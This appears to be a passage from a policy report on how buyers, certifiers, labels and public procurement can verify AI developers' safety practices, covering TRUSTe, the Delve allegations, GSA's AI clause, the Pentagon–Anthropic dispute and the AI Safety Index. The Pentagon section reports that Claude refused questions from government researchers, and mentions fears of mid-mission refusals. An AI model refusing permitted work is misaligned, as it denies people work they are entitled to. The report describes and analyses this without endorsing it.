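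His explanation is that TRUSTe issued seals without much checking, while dubious sites had the most to gain from them. For example, a seal might add only $1,000 to the yearly profit of a famous bookshop whose customers already trust it, but $20,000 to that of an unknown site that sells its visitors' email addresses. If the seal costs $5,000, only the unknown site will buy it. Strict rules change who applies for a certificate as well as who passes. If the unknown site earns $30,000 a year from selling addresses and the certifier requires applicants to stop, the site would have to give up $30,000 and pay $5,000 to gain $20,000, so it would not apply.

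Certifiers have little reason to write such rules if, as Edelman points out, they earn a fee only when they issue a certificate. Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* contrasts TRUSTe's results with those of BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements. The problem therefore lay in how TRUSTe ran its scheme and need not arise with every voluntary seal.

TRUSTe disputed the study, saying that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes erred towards calling sites untrustworthy, whereas an accreditation programme would err towards trusting them. It also said that some of Edelman's bad examples were no longer in its programme, and that a database error had put another on its customer list. The point about privacy has some force, because a site can keep to its privacy policy and still offer an unpleasant download. But a tester that is too harsh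 on every site would not by itself make certified sites look worse than others. Certified sites might have looked worse because they had more downloads and forms for the robots to test, but the difference remained when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites.

A little-known AI developer, whether careless or new, likewise has more to gain from a seal than a famous developer does. A certificate that requires only a form and a fee will attract both careless developers and new ones, and the hospital will have no way to tell them apart.

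### The allegations against Delve

Information-security certificates are also open to doubt, although auditors in that field have much longer experience than auditors of AI. In *Delve* (March 2026), the anonymous writer DeepDelver accused the start-up Delve of selling "fake compliance". Delve's software helps companies gather evidence for SOC 2, a report on how a company protects customers' data, and for ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the accusation that Delve fabricated evidence and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without proper testing.

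Inc. reports that investors had valued Delve at $300 million, and that customers including Lovable and Wispr Flow announced they were moving to its rivals. According to the consultancy Development Corporate, an anonymous investigation found the same standard text, including the same grammatical errors, in 99.8% of 494 SOC 2 reports.

Delve denies the accusations. In replies quoted by AIChief, it says customers can choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, and that "draft templates are not the same as 'pre-filled evidence'". It attributes the similar reports to standard industry templates. In April the start-up investor Y Combinator asked Delve to leave its programme, according to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal* (2026), but this does not prove the allegations.

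Repeated text is weaker evidence than it seems, because auditors often describe the same method in the same words. DeepDelver also alleges that the reports credited companies with controls they never had, which would be much more serious. The allegations remain unproven and do not concern ISO/IEC 42001.

Delve's business model raises a concern even if every report was honest. A platform that prepares a company's evidence and also introduces the auditor can send that auditor hundreds of customers. If she rejects too many of them, she risks losing the referrals, so she depends on the platform much as Gujarat's pollution auditors depended on the factories. IANS warns that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal consequences, so a buyer has reason to ask who introduced the auditor and which records she examined herself.

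### Singapore's labels for connected devices

Product labels work best when buyers are comparing many similar goods and have little time to read reports. Singapore's Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme rates internet-connected devices, such as routers, with up to four asterisks. Level 1 requires basic precautions, including software updates and a different default password for each device. At Level 2 the manufacturer must also have considered security while designing the product, and at Level 3 outside specialists analyse its software (The Straits Times, *Four levels of rating*, 2020). At Level 4, testers also try to break into the device. The label is valid for as long as the manufacturer supplies security updates, up to three years.

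The first two levels rely on the manufacturer's own declaration, according to an official interviewed by Cybersecurity Magazine. A shopper could easily assume that the government has tested every product that carries its label. The asterisks do distinguish tested security from declared security, but this helps only shoppers who know which levels require testing.

The scheme is voluntary for most devices but compulsory for home routers, which criminals can take over and use to attack other systems. Routers currently need Level 1, and MDDI's *Government to Raise Cybersecurity Labelling Requirements for Residential Routers (Factsheet)* (2026) announces that they will need Level 2 by 2027. The new rule will raise the standard for routers without requiring a laboratory to test each one. The authorities ask router manufacturers for extra evidence on several Level 1 requirements, so they don't rely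 only on the manufacturers' word.

Singapore has agreements with Finland, Germany and South Korea to recognise one another's labels, which saves manufacturers from repeating tests. South Korea's scheme requires laboratory tests even at its lowest level. Singapore therefore treats a product at South Korea's middle level, "Basic", as meeting its own Level 3, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *About Cybersecurity Labelling Scheme for IoT*. Such agreements require officials to compare both what each country's label claims and how the country checks those claims. AI certificates from different states would need the same comparison.

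The labels' effect on people's safety is harder to measure. The Atlantic Council's review of the scheme (2022) found that no manufacturer had chosen Level 3, and it described success as notoriously difficult to quantify. Counting labels or participating manufacturers does not show how many attacks the labelled devices prevented.

### The US Cyber Trust Mark

The United States announced a similar label in July 2023, but it had still not reached shoppers by late November 2026. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs the voluntary programme, which depends on private administrators to approve products and on laboratories to test them. The rules took effect in August 2024, but the lead administrator, UL Solutions, withdrew in December 2025, partly because of the FCC chairman's concerns about its ties to China. The FCC named the ioXt Alliance as the replacement in April 2026. Legal 500's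 *FCC Moves To Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that the commissioner now in charge, Olivia Trusty, aims to have labels on products in 2027.

The long-delayed programme still lacks agreed technical standards and test procedures, which the FCC will put out for comment separately. A shortage of willing administrators did not cause the delay, as the FCC (2026) had conditionally approved 11 by January. An AI label would also need agreed standards and test procedures, and experts agree less about how to test a model than about how to test a router's password.

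In October the FCC proposed that manufacturers renew their approval every three years. An administrator would assess the product against the current requirements and audit its security documents. Administrators would also test samples of products already on sale, and the FCC could order extra tests after a reported attack. Baby monitors, home cameras and children's products might face more frequent checks. The public can comment until 23 December, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). The FCC is also asking what should happen when an administrator withdraws, according to Geller's *FCC to propose regulations for Cyber Trust Mark IoT labeling program* (2026). That question is understandable after UL's departure.

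The label would carry a QR code that shoppers could scan for further details, such as how long the manufacturer will supply updates. Unlike the printed label, the linked page can be corrected after the product is sold.

### A label on a product that keeps changing

A three-year label is reasonable for a router because the features it covers seldom change. A router that left the factory with its own password, for example, will normally keep that feature through the manufacturer's updates, whereas an AI product can change every month.

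Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each major change has a 3% chance of undoing a feature that the label covers, independently of the others. A router with one major change a year goes through three during its three-year label, so the label has a 91% chance of still being accurate at the end (0.97³). A model with a major change every month goes through 36, and the chance falls to 33% (0.97³⁶). Testing the model every three months, as AIUC-1 does with agents, leaves three changes between tests, so the label has a 91% chance of still being accurate by the next test. Frequent testing can therefore make up for frequent change, but it means paying for 12 rounds of tests over the three years instead of one.

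A label on a model would also not reliably describe the products built on it, since the same model may write safe discharge letters in one program and reveal patients' details in another. The hospital's concerns about an AI developer also do not form a single scale of levels, as Singapore's asterisks do. A developer might have excellent security but badly documented data, and a single grade would hide the difference. The hygiene grades in Los Angeles combined many faults too, but they all concerned the cleanliness of one kitchen.

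A label could work better for a few facts about the developer that change slowly. It might give the date and AI Assurance Level of the last audit, and whether the auditor examined the security of the weights. A QR code or link could lead to a register that shows whether the finding still stands. The hospital could read this in a minute, but would still depend on the auditor to keep the register up to date.

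The table below compares labels with the other ways of informing buyers.

| | Mandatory disclosure | Mandatory audit | Voluntary certificate | Product label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Object examined** | The developer's own account of its training, tests and safety rules | The developer's practices, against a law, a standard or its own framework | Whatever the scope names: a management system, training data or an agent | A short list of product features |
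| **Coverage** | Every developer that the law includes | Every developer that the law includes | Companies that apply | Usually companies that apply; all home routers in Singapore |
| **Checker** | Often nobody before publication; a regulator may ask questions later | An outside auditor | A private certifier, accredited in some schemes | The manufacturer at low levels, a laboratory at higher ones |
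| **Payer** | The developer | Usually the developer; a central fund in the Gujarat experiment | The applicant | The manufacturer |
| **Lifespan** | Until the developer changes its model or its rules | Often a year, less if the model changes | Up to three years for ISO/IEC 42001, with yearly checks; quarterly tests for AIUC-1 | Up to three years in Singapore |
| **Ease of use** | Low: long documents without a common scale | Moderate, if the buyer can see the report | The badge is easy to recognise, but the scope takes work to read | High |
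| **Main failure** | True statements that do not help the buyer compare | An auditor who depends on the developer | A narrow scope, or easy rules that attract weak companies | A mark that outlasts the features it describes |

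## Government purchasing

A ministry that wants a model to sort benefit claims must announce what it wants, compare bids by criteria it published beforehand, and be ready to defend its choice to the losing bidders, so it cannot simply pick the developer it trusts most. These requirements slow the ministry down, but they also let it take a developer's production conditions into account at four points: when it decides who is eligible, scores the bids, sets the contract terms, and renews or terminates the contract.

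### From eligibility to renewal

An eligibility rule is the bluntest of these. The ministry might consider only models whose developer had passed a moderate-assurance (AAL-2) audit in the past year, however little other developers charged. But if only one of five bidders qualifies, that bidder has no rivals and can raise its price. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an association of companies that sell to the US government, warned in comments on draft AI rules that burdensome requirements can drive companies out of the government market. Its members have an interest in lighter requirements, but the risk is real while auditors are so scarce that a careful new developer may not find one.

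Scoring is more flexible, because a developer without an audit can still win if its bid is much better or cheaper. The contract covers the period after the ministry has chosen, when the developer might loosen a filter or replace the model. It can require the developer to report such changes, provide each new audit report, and let the ministry run its own tests. A promise to guard the model's weights is of little use unless the contract also specifies who may check that the developer is keeping it.

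Renewal matters because audit findings expire. A developer that lets its audit lapse could lose the following year's payments, but only if the ministry can realistically switch suppliers. If the contract is worth $10 million a year, and switching would cost $3 million and disrupt work for six months, the ministry will probably overlook a late audit, and the developer knows it. Terms that reduce the cost and disruption of switching, such as a right to export all data in a standard format, therefore make the safety terms easier to enforce.

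US federal buyers can already end contracts or decline to renew them over other risks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, says in *Upcoming RGO Acquisition Changes* (2026) that its contracting officers may remove a product, decline to extend a contract or terminate it if they cannot mitigate a supply-chain risk, such as foreign ownership or poor cybersecurity.

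### What ten points out of a hundred can buy

Suppose the ministry awards 50 points for the quality of the model's work, 40 for price and 10 for a verified safety audit. It uses a common formula for price:

price points = 40 × (lowest price / bidder's price).

Two developers tie on quality. One has no audit and bids $1 million, the lowest price, so it gets all 40 price points. The other has the audit and bids P million dollars. It wins if

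40/P + 10 > 40,

which means that P must be below 1.33. At $1.3 million it gets 30.8 points for price and 10 for the audit, and wins by 0.8. At $1.4 million it gets 38.6 in all and loses. The audit can therefore overcome a price gap of up to 33%.

If price carries W points and the careful developer leads by d points on everything else, it can charge up to W/(W − d) times the lowest price without losing. A 10-point lead therefore lets it charge a much higher premium when price carries fewer points.

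| Points for price | Largest price gap that 10 points can overcome |
|---|---|
| 20 | 100% |
| 30 | 50% |
| 40 | 33% |
| 60 | 20% |
| 90 | 12.5% |

An audit helps a developer only by the number of points it adds to its lead over the rival, and a generous marking scheme can shrink that lead. If the ministry gives 6 points to any developer that publishes a safety framework and 10 to one with an audit, the audited developer leads by only 4 points and can win with a price 11% higher than its rival's. If the rival instead gets no points for safety, but the audited model does slightly worse in the trial and loses 3 quality points, the lead is 7 points, enough to win with a price 21% higher.

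The effect of the audit points also depends on the formula for scoring price. Some buyers subtract points in proportion to how far a bid exceeds the lowest one, so a bid 10% higher loses 10% of the price points. Under that rule, the 10 audit points would offset a price gap of 25% instead of 33%.

Even the larger gap may cover little of a developer's costs. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-2 audit costs about $1 million or more. A developer that can charge just under $333,000 extra on each contract of this size would have to win four to cover the audit alone, not counting the precautions that the auditor examines.

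### Whether EU law allows those points

In the European Union, the ministry may score bids on how a product was made. Directive 2014/24, the main EU law on public purchasing, requires every award criterion to be linked to the subject of the contract. Under Article 67, a specific process of production can provide this link even if it is not part of the product's material substance. This wording suits credence qualities such as how a developer tested a model and guarded its weights, which the ministry cannot see in the benefit decisions.

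The rule draws heavily on a 2012 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice (case C-368/10). In 2008 the Dutch province of North Holland had invited bids to supply and manage its coffee machines, favouring products with the organic label EKO and the fair-trade label Max Havelaar. The European Commission took the Netherlands to court over the tender. The court accepted that a buyer could reward fair-trade ingredients, even though fair-trade terms do not change the coffee itself. But it ruled against the province on several points. The province had named labels instead of setting out the criteria behind them and accepting other proof that products met them. It had also asked bidders to show "socially responsible business" without saying clearly what that meant.

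The ministry would do better to list checkable facts in its tender, and accept any adequate evidence of them, than to demand "responsible AI", which would repeat the last mistake. For example, the tender could require that an outside team has tested the final model with its safeguards switched off.

Article 43 of the directive lets a buyer demand a particular label if all the label's requirements relate to the contract and rest on objective, verifiable criteria. The scheme must be open to every company, interested groups must have been able to take part in designing it, and an applicant may not control the body that sets the requirements. The buyer must also accept equivalent labels. A bidder that could not have obtained the label in time, through no fault of its own, may offer other evidence. This exception could matter a good deal, because a tender can close after about five weeks and even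 the most limited audit of a frontier developer takes weeks or months.

The required link is harder to establish for audits of whole companies. The directive's preamble excludes criteria about a bidder's general corporate policy, so the ministry can ask how the developer tested the model it is offering but probably cannot award points for a good safety culture. EU purchasers therefore need narrower criteria than the company-wide audits that Brundage and colleagues propose. They could still ask who can copy the weights of the model on offer and who approved its release, and the answers would reveal something about the company. It is harder to justify asking about internal models that the ministry will never use. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is similarly weak as evidence for a bid because it may not cover the model on offer.

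An older case about electricity supports this reading. In *EVN and Wienstrom* (C-448/01, 2003), Austrian authorities gave 45% of the marks for renewable power. The Court of Justice accepted that weight but objected that the authorities rewarded bidders for green electricity beyond the amount they planned to buy, because the extra supply had no link to the contract. It also held that a buyer treats bidders unequally if it scores a claim it neither intends nor is able to verify. A European ministry that gave points for unaudited safety statements would run the same legal risk.

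The EU has begun to revise these rules. The European Commission published an evaluation of the procurement directives in October 2025 and put a new Public Procurement Act on its work programme for 2026. The 2014 directive applies until a new law replaces it.

### What US federal buyers ask

Under American federal rules, agencies ask AI developers how their models are made mainly for reasons other than severe-risk safety. The rules are based on two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies. M-25-22, of April 2025, tells agencies to favour American AI, protect government data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. M-26-04, of December 2025, implements President Trump's order against "woke AI". It requires agencies to write two principles into their contracts for language models, "truth-seeking" (putting factual accuracy first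 and admitting uncertainty) and "ideological neutrality".

In October 2026 the Pentagon issued guidance on applying that memorandum. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that contractors may have to supply an acceptable-use policy, model documentation, help for users and a way to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, purchasing officials may also ask about training, evaluations, safeguards and content moderation. A contractor has 15 business days to answer a written notice that an output seems to break the principles.

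These questions come closer to covering production conditions than anything else in the federal rules. An official who asked for a model's evaluations might learn how carefully the developer tests. But the questions are meant to help the Pentagon judge whether a model's answers are accurate and neutral, and each part of the department may adapt the wording to its own purchases. A developer could fully satisfy the guidance while storing its model weights on poorly secured machines.

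### GSA's clause, from March to October

GSA went further with clause 552.239-7001, which has applied to its new solicitations since 19 October 2026. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says GSA also planned to add the clause to its standing supply contracts through an update in November.

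The March draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), would have required much more. It gave the government a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose" and barred the system from refusing requests because of the developer's "discretionary policies". A developer would have had to switch off its own usage limits for federal customers, whatever the limits' purpose. The June draft pulled back from that licence, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The June draft also protected trade secrets from the duty to supply documentation. Mondaq (2026) traces most of the later changes.

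| Subject | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government's use of the model | Any lawful purpose, regardless of the developer's own policies | A narrower licence | A licence to use the model, which usually remains the contractor's |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | No ban on foreign components | As much US-run AI as possible; disclosure of changes made for foreign governments |
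| Neutrality | Two "unbiased AI principles" | The principles, plus a ban on introducing partisan bias | Reasonable efforts to be accurate and objective |
| Other suppliers | The contractor answers for every AI provider | Separate duties for four kinds of supplier | Duties for subcontractors that handle government data |
| Suspension of use | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |

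The final text also limits what a contractor pays towards removing a system after a termination for cause. The cap is 25% of the value of the affected order, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026).

Most of the clause concerns data. Contractors must keep government data apart from other customers' data, delete it when the contract ends, and report any incident that may affect it within 72 hours of discovery. They may not use the data to train or improve models unless the contract expressly allows it. This last rule affects how developers make their next models by limiting what they can train on, but its purpose is to protect the government's secrets.

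The duties on foreign influence are also about control. MeriTalk reports that a contractor must disclose whether anyone modified the model at a foreign government's request or to comply with its requirements. A developer that strengthened its safeguards to satisfy the EU's AI Act might have to declare the change. This would not disqualify the developer, but the clause bases disclosure on the rule's foreign origin, regardless of whether the change made the model safer.

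GSA removed most references to "unbiased AI principles", keeping less of the neutrality language than critics had feared. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, greeted the change with "Hallelujah" (Will 2026, *‘Hallelujah’*). Contractors must still supply documents and testing methods connected with the principles on request, and the government may test a model for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that nobody has defined this phrase.

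Two provisions address safety more broadly. The government may run its own automated tests for safety, among other subjects, and the contractor must report within seven calendar days any change that materially weakens the model's guardrails. Both rights would be useful to the hospital, but they apply to the product's behaviour, and the notice can arrive after users have had the weaker model for days. The clause does not set a severe-risk standard, such as a duty to test for help with biological weapons, follow a safety framework, secure the weights or hire an outside auditor.

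The clause's clearest incentive for developers to disclose how they built a model is in its section on foreign control. Contractors don't have to pass that section's requirements down to the developer of a "fully open model", who must publish the model's architecture, weights, code and datasets. A model with public weights but private training data does not qualify. Few commercial developers will publish their training data to get contractors this exemption, but GSA has written a workable definition of full openness into a contract.

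### California's order

In March 2026, California Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-5-26 directed state agencies to recommend new certifications for companies that want to sell AI to the state. Vendors would attest to and explain their safeguards against a different set of harms, namely illegal content, harmful bias and civil rights violations.

This "certification" is only a disclosure. It also covers how people might misuse the model or be harmed by it more than how the developer guards against catastrophe. The state could ask for more without new testing, because SB 53 already requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks. A purchasing officer could require a vendor to name the framework that covers its model and report any breach of it. The independent verification organisations that California will designate under SB 813 could later check what vendors report.

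### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In its most forceful recent use of purchasing power, the US government tried to make a developer drop its own restrictions. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told his department that its AI contracts should allow "any lawful use". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the following dates from the appeal court's opinion. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept the new term. Anthropic refused on 26 February. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, and three days later the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

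Two courts have reached opposite results because Hegseth used two laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on the first designation. She found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

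The Pentagon argues that it cannot rely on a supplier that decides which operations its product will support. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that two pieces of evidence persuaded the majority: Claude had refused questions from researchers at a government agency, and the company had said that a possible operation would breach its terms. The department feared that people could die if the model refused a request during a mission. The court held that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) requires a reasonable judgement of risk, but not proof of hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought that the Act does require such intent.

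Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, restated the position on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that weapons developers make up much of the department's supply chain, so a model they are not allowed to use for weapons is a risk to that supply chain.

Anthropic argues that the government punished it for speaking about AI safety, and that the court's majority stretched a law aimed at hostile foreign actors to cover any contractor. Some of the evidence against the company is thin. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic had later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. The court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory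 push updates. That is true of almost any developer, so the same reasoning would let the department exclude many other developers it fell out with.

Anthropic asked the full court in October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its decision first and found its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the administration urged the court to refuse, saying that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major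 panel rulings that had favoured the executive.

The dispute concerned usage limits rather than production conditions, so it does not show that federal buyers penalise careful testing or well-guarded weights. The former officials fear a wider effect, arguing that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to exclusion. That is a prediction, and Anthropic itself gave up the contracts and kept its two limits. But a smaller developer with the Pentagon as its main customer could hardly have done the same, and the ruling may discourage such developers from setting similar limits.

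To address this risk, California's executive order directs state officials to review federal supply-chain designations themselves, so a company excluded by the federal government does not automatically lose its state contracts.

### How much leverage public buyers have

Direct government spending is small compared with the revenue of the largest developers. The Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. For a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue, $200 million is 0.5%. At a 25% profit margin, the contract would earn the developer $50 million. That would justify one year of a precaution costing $50 million a year, and only if the developer would lose the entire contract without it.

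Exclusion can cost a developer far more than its own contracts because it also affects companies that use its models in their products. Defence contractors had to consider removing Claude from their work for the department. Anthropic, a party to the litigation, says it has lost billions of dollars of business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. No court has confirmed this estimate. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it went public on 19 November.

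Government buyers can also depend on their suppliers. The military used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report reposted by Freedom Bunker. Even the Pentagon's threat to stop buying a product is weak if it cannot do without that product for a few months.

Very low prices weaken scoring in particular. In August 2025 GSA announced that OpenAI and Anthropic would each offer their products to federal agencies for $1, and Google for 47 cents. Under the ministry's formula, a 47-cent bid would get 40 points for price and a $1 bid 18.8, so a 53-cent difference would count for twice as much as the audit. An agency can avoid this by estimating what it will pay over several years, including after the introductory price ends. EU law also lets buyers fix the price and compare bids on quality alone, and requires them to question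 a bid that looks abnormally low.

Terminating a one-dollar contract puts little direct pressure on the developer, which loses almost no revenue. The developer may still care about losing several hundred thousand officials who are used to its product, and the full-price contract it hopes to sign later. An agency that wants safety terms should therefore negotiate them before its staff come to depend on the product.

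Many agencies buy AI from a reseller, or from an integrator that builds the model into a larger system, and never deal with the developer. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) points out that such a contractor remains responsible under GSA's clause even if it does not control the model, and may depend on the developer for information about changes and incidents. The contractor must give 30 days' notice before it replaces a model. If the developer withdraws the model, the contractor has five business days to report the withdrawal and must make its best efforts to provide access to the successor. It can meet these duties and still know little about how the developer trained or tested the new model. A large integrator might negotiate for that information, but a small reseller has to accept the developer's standard terms.

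Open-weight models widen the gap because a contractor can download one and run it on its own machines without signing anything with the developer. PSC (2026), which represents government contractors, called the June draft's duties for these developers unworkable, and the final clause instead ties duties to the handling of government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued for this over the summer: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That rule is sensible for protecting data but wrong for disclosing production conditions, because a developer that never touches the agency's data has still decided how to train and test the model. An agency that wants to know about those decisions has to make the information a condition of the purchase and accept that some resellers will be unable to bid.

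GSA's clause lets contractors support their vetting of subcontractors with existing audit or certification material. If developers had such reports ready, a reseller could attach one to its bid without special access. Someone in the agency would then have to understand the report, and a contracting officer who buys software, vehicles and cleaning services cannot be expected to notice that an audit left out the machines that store the model's weights.

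Pooling would give agencies more expertise and bargaining power. If 200 agencies each spent 40 hours on the same audit report, they would spend 8,000 hours in total and might reach 200 different conclusions. A central team of specialists could spend 400 hours on it and send every agency a two-page verdict. GSA already writes one clause for many buyers and can add it to existing supply contracts in bulk, so it could ask for safety evidence on the same scale. Public hospitals and town councils could copy GSA's wording, but they could not see all the evidence behind the team's verdict. For example, GSA's March draft would have barred the government from disclosing a contractor's confidential documents unless the law specifically required it, so a hospital outside the federal system would have had to rely on the verdict alone.

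## Business customers, consumers and insurers

A private company doesn't have to publish its criteria or defend its choice to losing bidders, so it can buy from the developer it considers most careful. The hospital's software supplier could do this when it picks a model for its letter-writing product. But the supplier would learn a good deal from the usual steps of a business purchase about how the developer will treat its data, and little about how the developer made the model.

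### What a company asks before it buys

After a trial, the supplier's security staff would normally send the developer a questionnaire, often a long one. The developer answers much of it by attaching documents such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report. The questions below are examples of what the supplier might ask.

| Question | What it concerns | Likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Do you encrypt our data and delete it on request? | The customer's data | SOC 2 report, contract |
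| Which subcontractors can see our data? | The customer's data | A list of subcontractors |
| How soon will you tell us about a breach? | The customer's data | Contract |
| Do you train models on what we send you? | The customer's data, and the training of later models | Contract |
| Where did this model's training data come from? | Production conditions | Public summary |
| Who can copy the model's weights? | Production conditions | A general description in the safety framework |
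| Who tested the model before release, and with what access? | Production conditions | System card |
| Did you follow your own safety framework? | Production conditions | An outside audit, if there is one |

The first four questions are routine, because a leak of patients' letters would hurt the supplier directly. The supplier would probably have to add most of the others itself. A good SOC 2 report doesn't settle them, because such a report, like an ISO certificate, may not cover the machines that store the weights.

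Raconteur reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute made 1.8 million attempts to break the safeguards of 22 models and found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. The institute did not name the models, so buyers cannot use the results to choose between them.

The supplier's lawyers then negotiate warranties, which are promises in the contract that certain facts are true. Developers commonly promise that the service will work broadly as documented, and some agree to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output. The copyright promise depends on how the developer trained the model, but it compensates the customer without revealing anything about the training data. The supplier could ask for a more informative warranty, such as one stating that an outside team tested this version with its safeguards off. However,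 contracts often cap damages at about a year's fees, so if the supplier pays $200,000 a year, a false warranty would cost the developer at most about $200,000.

Many companies shorten the process by buying through a cloud marketplace run by Amazon, Microsoft or Google, where they already have an account. The model appears on their existing bill, and their security staff have already approved the cloud company. But that approval covers how the cloud company handles data, not the developer's practices. A marketplace could do more for disclosure than any single customer. If it displayed the date and assurance level of each developer's last audit beside the price, thousands of buyers would see them while choosing.

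### What people say and what they pay for

An early study of AI labels, *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski et al., 2023), drew on interviews with 12 people and a survey of 302. Labels increased participants' reported trust and their stated willingness to use an AI system, especially where the stakes were high. Participants did not have to give up money or a better product to get the label, so the study measured only stated preferences.

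Later findings are mixed. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), a study of automated investment advice, cites a 2024 experiment in which AI certification labels had no effect. It also cites 2020 research in which a label raised people's trust only up to a point and did not increase trust in models they already trusted. The 2020 result fits the evidence from eBay, where badges helped sellers with short records more.

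The same study shows why surveys can mislead. It cites research in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations very important when looking for a financial adviser, but investors can say this without acting on it. The study sensibly examined investment behaviour as well as reported trust, because someone may say that verification makes no difference to her and still entrust more money to a verified adviser.

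The experiment in *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026) comes closer to a purchase. Participants could use a personalised AI service that might leak their data, and they bid for a label that ruled out a leak. Those who chose personalisation bid more than those who did not, although economic theory predicted they would bid less. On average, they also offered more than the label was worth to them. Across all participants, the average bid was close to the theoretical optimum.

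This result is encouraging for a developer that protects its customers' data. It is weaker evidence of demand for secure weights, because the label protected the bidder's own information. The label also guaranteed that no leak would occur, and according to the study, real verification labels may not be able to send such a strong signal. An auditor who has sampled a developer's logs cannot come close to guaranteeing that no leak will occur.

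In practice, businesses seem to choose AI products mostly for usefulness and price. Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026) attributes Anthropic's gains in the spring to its coding tool, Claude Code. Safety features can even put customers off. According to Mint's *The AI price war is heating up*, some Claude users balked at the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable 5 model when it came out in June. Users notice when a model refuses a request but don't see how its developer guards the weights, so a developer can lose sales over guardrails and may gain none from securing its weights.

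### The AI Safety Index

Buyers who cannot examine a developer themselves can consult a published rating. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the best-known rating of developers' safety practices. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks, published the latest edition in July. Its staff collected evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent each company 35 questions. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six categories covering 37 indicators, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each category, counting an A as 4 and an F as 0, and then averaged the six category scores.

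| Developer | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Information sharing | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- | D | No |
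| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | D- | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also raises a company's grade directly, as one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Participation rose from three of seven companies in July 2025 to five of eight that December, and was five of nine in 2026. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said in Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025) that companies were taking the index more seriously. That progress seems to have stalled in 2026, when for the first time xAI did not answer.

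Critics can fairly say that the index rewards documentation. If xAI had raised its information-sharing grade from a D to a B by publishing more, without changing how it works, its overall score would have risen from 0.65 to 0.98, moving it from seventh place to fifth and from an F to a D-. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, in last place, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral releases models that anyone can download and modify, which may explain some of its low marks but not why it publishes no safety framework.

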